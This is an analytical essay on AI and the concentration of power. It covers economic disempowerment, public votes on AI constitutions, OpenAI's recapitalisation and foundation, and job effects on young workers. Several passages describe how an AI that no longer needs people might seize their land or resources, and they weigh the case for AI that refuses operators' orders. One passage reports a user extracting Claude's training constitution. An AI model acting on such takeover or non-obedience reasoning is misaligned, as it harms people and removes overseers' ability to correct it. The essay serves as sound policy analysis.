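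Pensioners offer some support for this answer. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. But pensioners live among people who still work and serve in the army, and those people would object if the government stopped counting their parents' votes. Nobody knows how a democracy would behave if almost no citizen had the leverage that comes from working or serving in the army.

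*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) responds to two related hopes. The first is that AI will make the world so rich that looking after people costs almost nothing. The paper argues that people need land, food and energy, and that an AI able to outbid them for these could leave them worse off. It defines δ as what people lose if bargaining with the AI fails. δ is zero if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, and positive if it wants their resources.

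The second hope is that property rights and contracts will protect people, because an AI that trades with them profits from keeping its word. The paper argues that this works only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement. Suppose a company run by AI earns 5 a year from trading with a town, and could make a one-time gain of 40 by taking the town's land and ending the trade. Ten years of trade bring in 50, so the company respects the town's rights. If machines then replace most of what the town sells and the company earns only 1 a year from trade, ten years bring in 10, and taking the land becomes more profitable.

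The paper accepts that laws would protect people if those laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. Who would enforce such laws is a better question than whether people will have formal rights, and it also applies to the hope that people will keep the vote.

Current data cannot settle much of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real use of language models. It focuses on situational disempowerment, in which someone loses an accurate view of reality or acts against her own values. Deferring to an AI does not count by itself, since taking good advice can be sensible. The paper treats Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as a more permanent and structural form of the problem, and predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

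One of the two forms can occur without the other. A woman who uses AI with perfect judgement might still lose her job because her employer needs fewer people, and nothing in her chat records would look wrong. Better evidence for the larger scenario would come from figures on wages, sources of government revenue, and how closely government decisions follow public opinion.

### The case against obedient AI

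Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, summarises the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that liberal democracies should not try to build obedient artificial general intelligence. If such a system vastly exceeded human intelligence and reliably did what its operators wanted, whoever controlled it would have nearly absolute power, which could lead to lasting totalitarianism or military catastrophe. Friederich would prefer AI that belongs to democratic institutions and does not serve an operator, and he imagines several generations building it as a shared social project.

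Friederich identifies a real drawback of successful alignment, but his alternative has one too. If a system does not take orders, its built-in values determine what it does. If those values turn out to be bad, people may be unable to correct them, whereas they could at least give an obedient system new instructions. A powerful system acting on its own idea of the good might also have to override many people who disagree with it.

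Developers could train models to follow ordinary instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would block some of the routes to power described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, if the developers didn't keep a version without the refusal for their own use. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an illegal seizure of power, and some have proposed making that decision more legitimate by giving the public input into a model's rules.

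### Safety measures that concentrate power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some measures against catastrophe could concentrate power. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful models, such as requiring licences for developers or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

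Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a restriction that works today would need more and more intrusive policing to keep working, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. The restriction would also leave the market to a few large companies, which would gain power. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes society more fragile.

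They also doubt that a model can recognise much misuse. A request for a polite email to an employee looks the same whether it comes from her manager or from a thief who will add a malicious link. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and tools that find software flaws before attackers do. This strategy, which they call resilience, relies on many people having access to good models.

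The main reply, from research on misuse, is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Defence is also slower in some fields than in others. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and a single successful attacker could kill a great many people in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have society guard later steps, such as the purchase of synthetic DNA, than the model, but that protection can fail if even one supplier is careless.

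The case for restriction therefore seems stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. But even a justified restriction creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping a model's parameters secret while letting courts, legislators from opposing parties, universities and outside auditors use its full capabilities under supervision. These outsiders could then check what the company's executives were able to do with the model, though the company would still own it and keep the profits.

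### How 272 experts ranked the concentration of power

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated the harm they expected by 2030, once on the assumption that nobody took additional measures and once on the assumption that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

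| Risk | Severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The exact order means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. Power centralization's place among the gravest risks is more informative. It also came second when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts expected practical measures to help less with power centralization than with misalignment. With these measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9% for misalignment and from 18% to 11% for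 power centralization.

The 18% covers more than the risk of an AI-enabled coup. The full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert could rate it highly because of unequal profits alone. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as summaries of the experts' beliefs, and the 95% confidence interval for this one runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

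For most of the 24 risks, the experts judged that the public and AI users were the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose models. That division makes sense for most dangers. An aircraft maker, for example, can do more to prevent crashes than a passenger can. It works less well for concentration of power, because developers and governments may benefit from the harm they are supposed to prevent. One expert observed that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

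### Safety research and its users

Many of the people who wrote about these dangers work in AI safety. Kulveit leads an alignment research group in Prague, and David Krueger, one of his co-authors, also helped write ARCHES, the 2020 research agenda on extinction. Davidson compares AI-enabled coups with AI takeover and thinks many of the same safeguards would help against both. This is evidence against the view that safety researchers ignore power, but it doesn't show that they spend much time on it. Most of the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted were technical work on models.

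Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, argues that researchers who do such technical work also need to think about power. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he addresses researchers who hope to find a technical field in which any progress is sure to help humanity, so that they need not worry about companies or politics. He says no such field exists, not even technical safety or alignment, because whether an advance helps depends on who applies it and for what purpose.

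A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably could help a hospital prevent dangerous mistakes or help a ruler make an automated police force more obedient. It may also let a company release a powerful product before regulators are ready for it. A researcher therefore needs what Critch calls a social model, an account of who will use the work, what they want and what constrains them.

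A researcher can at least ask who will get her method first and what that person could do with it, even though engineers may be poor at predicting politics and nobody expects them to write the laws.

Even researchers who take power seriously mostly ask whether someone could seize it or whether humanity could lose it permanently. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, a blog post based on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, applies a stricter standard. Dahl held that people affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it, and a right to oppose it. A company that decides alone who may use its model, and on what terms, fails this standard even if nobody tries to seize power.

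## Public votes on the rules an AI model follows

A company could come closer to Dahl's standard by asking the public which rules its models should follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. The company acknowledged in its policy memo on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that a few developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little say.

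The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like that one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal paper from 2026, calls this method more transparent than ordinary human feedback, because people can read and debate the principles but cannot see why thousands of paid raters preferred one answer to another. Using written principles also lets people who know nothing about programming write the rules.

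### A constitution from 38,252 votes

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

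The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

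In a simple majority vote, a large group could have outvoted a small one every time. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, A and B, with about 65% of people in A. The score for a statement *s* is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

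Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but its score is the two groups' rates multiplied together, 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so this statement would be excluded.

The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough subjects for the software to group them together. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each group and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether anything like this happened.

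Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What the public's principles changed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

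Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. For the last two rows of the table, people chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer each time. The researchers converted these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
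| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's principles therefore barely reduced the model's ability. The difference in harmlessness only just reached statistical significance, and a gap of 22 points means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time.

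The model with the public constitution also did better on a test of social bias, showing less bias in all nine categories. The test asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. But the test's questions mostly make a person's group obvious, so it could easily miss the prejudice against dialects that Hofmann and colleagues found.

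On a survey of political opinions, the model trained on the public's principles resembled the American public slightly less than the model with Anthropic's constitution did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. Many people may want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, even if they have strong views themselves. The model trained on the public's principles was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

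Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied this for individual principles in a constitution. A participant who voted for clear answers therefore could not find out how closely the model followed that principle.

The model with the public constitution was a research model, but Anthropic used one idea from the exercise in a product. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic decided which idea to take, and the participants had no vote on what happened to the rest.

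### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, chosen by OpenAI, and ranked four possible answers to each without reading the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking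 model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. Participants had supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed a decision on it.

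OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, because a participant who judges one persuasive message at a time cannot see how a million such messages would affect an election. But OpenAI could have presented this argument to the participants and asked them to vote again. It acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them, and that a largely automated process may not have enough legitimacy.

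Changing the Spec also does not change a model straight away. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because training can lag behind it. Staff from many departments approve the final text, and public feedback is one of several things they consider. Outsiders can read OpenAI's published tests of how well its models comply, whereas the participants in Anthropic's experiment had no such tests.

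In January 2026, OpenAI released more data from the same survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but in a neutral tone that did not scold him. The researchers also made a shorter version of the data, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager's prompt, this version includes a legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype but not the moral objection.

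Someone has to settle such conflicts, and the method they choose can decide the result. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group. They present the data as a tool for diagnosing how models behave, and say the criteria represent the participants, "not OpenAI". Outsiders can use the data to criticise a model, but OpenAI has not promised to follow it.

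### Claude's constitution of 2026

Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. It lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges contributions from other staff and external reviewers. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the constitution's 84 pages are addressed mainly to Claude, whereas OpenAI says it writes its Model Spec mainly for people.

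Anthropic was using Claude's constitution before the public could read it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Anthropic soon confirmed that it had used the document in training. In its announcement of the constitution, the company now says that publication lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. An article on Lawfare, a legal and policy website, leaves open whether people who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

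*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, objects that the document's answer to who decides is "Anthropic decides". It also argues that legislatures, not one chief executive, should decide whether AI may pick bombing targets, and that such a thorough text makes questions the public should still debate look settled. The last objection is fair, but detail alone does not prevent debate. Critics can dispute a detailed published rule more easily than a vague one, and much more easily than one they have never seen.

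### Why asking people is not the same as answering to them

As tests of democratic accountability, the exercises did better on explanation than on judgement:

| Exercise | Who explained | Who judged | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The researchers, in a paper with public data | 1,002 Americans, who voted on statements but not on the finished model | Anthropic |
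| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI, in a post about its methods and decisions | About 1,000 people, who ranked answers but did not review the new rules | OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic, in the text and an announcement | External reviewers, and any reader after publication | Anthropic |

Both companies chose to explain themselves, but participants had no way to impose consequences. If Anthropic had discarded the public constitution, or OpenAI had rejected every proposal, the participants could not have delayed a model or removed an executive. Customers can leave and legislators can pass laws, but neither group needs a survey to do so. Customers' ability to leave also doesn't help Deepak P's rejected applicant, because the employer is the customer.

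Consultation can still improve a rule by giving the decision-maker information, but it does not give other people a way to correct him, as accountability does. Suppose a landlord asks his tenants about noise and moves the start of quiet hours from midnight to ten. The new rule is better because the tenants know when they sleep, but he can change it back next month and they cannot stop him. If an elected council consulted nobody and wrote a worse rule, the tenants could vote the council out.

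Information may be enough when a company and the public want the same thing. Clearer answers for disabled users, for example, also make a better product. Information is least likely to be enough when a rule would cost the company money or limit its power, and the exercises hardly addressed such rules. Participants helped decide how a chatbot should talk, but not who may buy it, whether an army may use it or who keeps the profits. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that their method does not cover a company's governance and could distract from work on public input there.

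De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, make a broader criticism of companies that define safety for everyone. They studied 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers and found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments, while leaving it unclear who is accountable. In their view, this language makes companies look like responsible guardians and limits outside oversight. The study is a close reading of what the companies wrote, so it cannot show whether regulators or the public believe it.

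An older dispute shows why the definition of safety matters. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition system, by comparing members of Congress with arrest photographs. Of the members the system wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU called the system unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold below the level it recommended for such a task. By Amazon's definition, a system is safe if it works when customers follow the instructions, but a person at risk of wrongful arrest also needs to know whether the police will follow those instructions.

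### Speed, expertise and minorities

An AI company can be held accountable for its rules without getting them approved in advance. Many central banks set interest rates without asking parliament and answer to it afterwards. An AI company could likewise change a rule quickly and then have to defend it to a body with the power to reverse it. This would leave room for fast changes, which defenders of company control can argue are necessary because AI changes faster than public institutions do. OpenAI usually tries to keep its Spec no more than three months ahead of its current models, and few legislatures could approve rules at that pace.

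The public's lack of expertise is a problem for surveys. Participants in Anthropic's survey saw no examples of how a model would apply their principles, could not discuss them with one another and did not have to choose between conflicting principles. Huang and colleagues suggest fixing the first two problems and note that conflicts will need much more human input. But the people affected by a model know some relevant things that an engineer may not, such as which answers a blind user's screen reader garbles.

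The danger to minorities is the most serious of the three objections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective process as "a kind of rule by the majority", and the example of disabled voters shows how group-aware consensus can fail to prevent majority rule. A company's staff might protect an unpopular group better than a vote would. But the group would then depend on the goodwill of people it cannot remove, and those people could change their minds or be replaced. Democracies usually protect minorities with rights that courts enforce, even against a majority.

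Dobbe and colleagues propose channels for dissent during the design, training and use of an AI system. If a filter kept removing the posts of a woman who speaks African American English, she could use such a channel to object, even if most voters had never noticed the problem. The company would be accountable to her only if someone outside it also had the authority to order a change.

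## OpenAI's promise that its technology will benefit everyone

Besides consulting people about how its models should behave, OpenAI has made it its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Safety alone cannot fulfil this promise, which also depends on how the gains are divided.

### From free research to capped profits

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It told the American tax authorities in 2016 that it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. It intended to make its research freely available and planned no commercial products or joint ventures with businesses, so there would have been no profits to divide.

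OpenAI's 2018 Charter listed broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety as separate principles, not the first as part of the second. OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Under the safety principle, it also promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The principle on benefits included no commitment this concrete, and OpenAI did not specify who should receive how much.

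OpenAI came closest to setting a rule in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Meanwhile, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

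### What replaced the cap

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says the plan would have made the nonprofit a separate charity with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security". The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed the company to change the plan.

When OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. Owners' returns are no longer capped, because they all hold ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about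 $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and other investors and employees held 47%. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It will receive those shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price has risen, the more shares it will get. OpenAI calls the possible extra equity "significant" but gives no number.

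OpenAI's nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million, plus a claim on future profits that might never have paid anything. By the end of the year, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares about $26.8 billion. These figures come from a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report.

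### When a quarter of everything is worth less than the rest

Whether the nonprofit made a good exchange depends on how much money the business eventually makes. Let *V* be everything it ever pays to its owners, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. In the simplest version of a cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and after that it gets *V* − *C*. With a 26% stake it gets 0.26*V* from the first dollar. The two are equal when

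*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C* / 0.74

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *C* is $500 billion. The break-even point is then about $676 billion:

| Hypothetical total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
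| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely successful, but much worse if it becomes the most profitable company in history. The promise was about the second case. An AGI that could do most intellectual work might earn sums like those in the last row of the table, and the other owners would then receive $7.4 trillion instead of $500 billion.

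OpenAI has not published the true caps, and the break-even point depends on them. If *C* were $2 trillion, the break-even point would be about $2.7 trillion. The warrant would also return some of the difference to the foundation in the most profitable cases.

Stakes also shrink when a company sells new shares. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the foundation bought none, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. That stake was worth about $190 billion, so the foundation became richer on paper even though its claim on future profits shrank. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* describes another round in November 2026, which would reduce the percentage slightly more.

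The best argument for removing the cap is that investors might have refused to put such sums into a capped company. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, makes a related point in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its stake grows with the company. But in the $2 trillion row, the foundation's 26% brings in $520 billion, and a capped company would have given the nonprofit the same amount by paying out only $1.02 trillion in total. With these figures, removing the cap helps the nonprofit only if doing so roughly doubles what the company pays out.

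### Firmer terms for safety than for sharing

The two attorneys general were able to set conditions because they could have gone to court over the recapitalisation. This is closer to democratic accountability than a survey is, because voters elect both of them and OpenAI had to satisfy them. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), but only Delaware's voters can remove her.

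On safety and security issues, the conditions require directors of the business to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business but can attend all its meetings. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) also required a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters, and required advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers.

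The conditions on money are looser. Delaware's attorney general hired a financial adviser to help check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. California's attorney general agreed not to object, partly because OpenAI represented that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". The business must report publicly on its mission every year and provide, free of charge, the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs. If the business and the foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

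California's agreement sets no minimum for the foundation's stake or its annual giving. Most new shares that carry a vote on directors need the foundation's approval, which protects its control of the business. The agreement gives it no similar veto over shares that only dilute its part of the profits. The foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but it doesn't have to give notice when its percentage stake falls.

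The strict rule for directors applies only to safety and security issues, which the agreement does not define. Suppose the board is deciding whether to sell software that replaces call-centre staff. If safety covers only misuse and loss of control, the directors may weigh shareholders' profits against the mission. Few boards would voluntarily adopt Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which includes economic harm. Under that definition, the job losses would be a safety issue and the directors could not consider profit.

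The conditions on money are weaker partly because fair sharing is harder to put into a contract. A court can easily establish whether a committee had the power to stop a release, but it would struggle to decide whether humanity had received enough. The foundation's directors also still have a legal duty to the mission and the public, which the attorneys general can enforce. But a minimum percentage or yearly payout would have been as easy to check as anything in the safety clauses.

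Some critics doubt that even the safety terms will work. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, but he was back within days, so the episode supports Weissman's view as much as it contradicts it. At the time of the recapitalisation, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The terms require a second director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board within a year, but most of the people who supervise the company for the public will still sit on the board of the business too.

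Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at the start, sued it, accusing it of betraying its mission. A California jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

### What the foundation has given away

The nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, says it had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

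One billion dollars is about 0.6% of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation. If it did, American law would generally require it to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion.

It has some good reasons to start slowly. It had to hire people who know how to give money away, and most of its wealth is stock in a company that is not yet publicly traded. Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public before 2027. Selling early would also give up any later growth. But unlisted shares can still be sold. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning to let employees sell theirs at the $852 billion valuation, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

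Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether this was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had also subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it, as part of litigation over the restructuring. That is a poor way to treat people whose advice it says it wants. In 2025, a temporary advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had recommended that OpenAI consult communities extensively about its grants, but the board's guidance was not binding.

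Who benefits depends as much on the foundation's priorities as on the amount it has. Divided equally among 8 billion people, $167 billion comes to about $21 each, so it makes sense to fund projects that help many people at once. The $25 billion is for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means protecting society against AI's risks. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists safer models and defences against biological threats as parts of the resilience programme. Some of the money that OpenAI presents as humanity's share of the gains will therefore pay for safety work that a careful developer might have to fund anyway.

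OpenAI's main reply is that philanthropy is only one way of keeping the promise. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois has said that the best way to fulfil the mission is to make products that help people solve problems, and that OpenAI offers many of them free. This is a serious point, because a student who gets good free tutoring from ChatGPT gains something that does not appear in the foundation's accounts. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether the product serves humanity is as important a question as what happens to the money.

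### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most people own no part of an AI company and will never receive a grant from one. They get their income from work, so wages and jobs will probably affect them far more than anything the foundation does.

The best-known evidence is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study by three Stanford researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The first version, from August 2025, used records from the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people do them, and they affected the number of jobs more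 than pay.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 update put the employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI at 19%. For every 1,000 who would have held such jobs if employment had kept pace with their peers', only 810 did. This can happen without dismissals if employers hire fewer beginners. The update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a general collapse in employment.

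Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that a language model can do are mostly done at a computer, often from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work at home might prefer to hire people who already know the job. Employers would then hire fewer young workers in these occupations even if AI had no effect. The 2025 version offers some evidence against this explanation, because its results held up when it excluded occupations suited to remote work. But that also removes many of the jobs most exposed to AI, which weakens the test.

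Other researchers, including Wu, have found no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to Danish employment records and found no significant change in earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. They could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. This average can hide losses among beginners, and people who were not hired are not counted among the workers who use chatbots. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. The Danish and American results can therefore both be right, and neither shows how much of the gap among young Americans is due to AI.

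### How a safe system costs someone a job

Suppose an insurer employs ten junior clerks at $40,000 each. It buys an AI system for $30,000 a year that lets six clerks do the work of ten. The system is accurate and secure, follows instructions and treats every group of customers alike. The insurer saves $130,000 a year, while four people lose a combined $160,000 a year in wages or are never hired.

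The software would pass a safety test, because the only harm is in how the gains and losses are distributed. The insurer has every right to buy better software, and some of its savings may reach customers through lower premiums. The four clerks may find other work, perhaps better work, but if they don't, nobody is obliged to compensate them for their loss.

The foundation's stake would return little of this. If the developer is OpenAI and it pays out a profit of $10,000 on the sale, the foundation's 26% stake brings it $2,600, or less than 2% of the lost wages. If the developer is one of OpenAI's competitors, the foundation gets nothing. One company's promise covers only its own profits, even though anyone's AI can cause job losses.

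### Grants, a government stake or a tax

OpenAI has begun to address jobs more directly. In May 2026 its foundation committed an initial $250 million to tracking AI's effects on the economy, supporting workers who face disruption soon and finding ways to spread the benefits more widely, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push* (2026). Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, and Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to". The same week, Altman said that fears of a "jobs apocalypse" were overblown and that he had not seen the white-collar layoffs he once expected.

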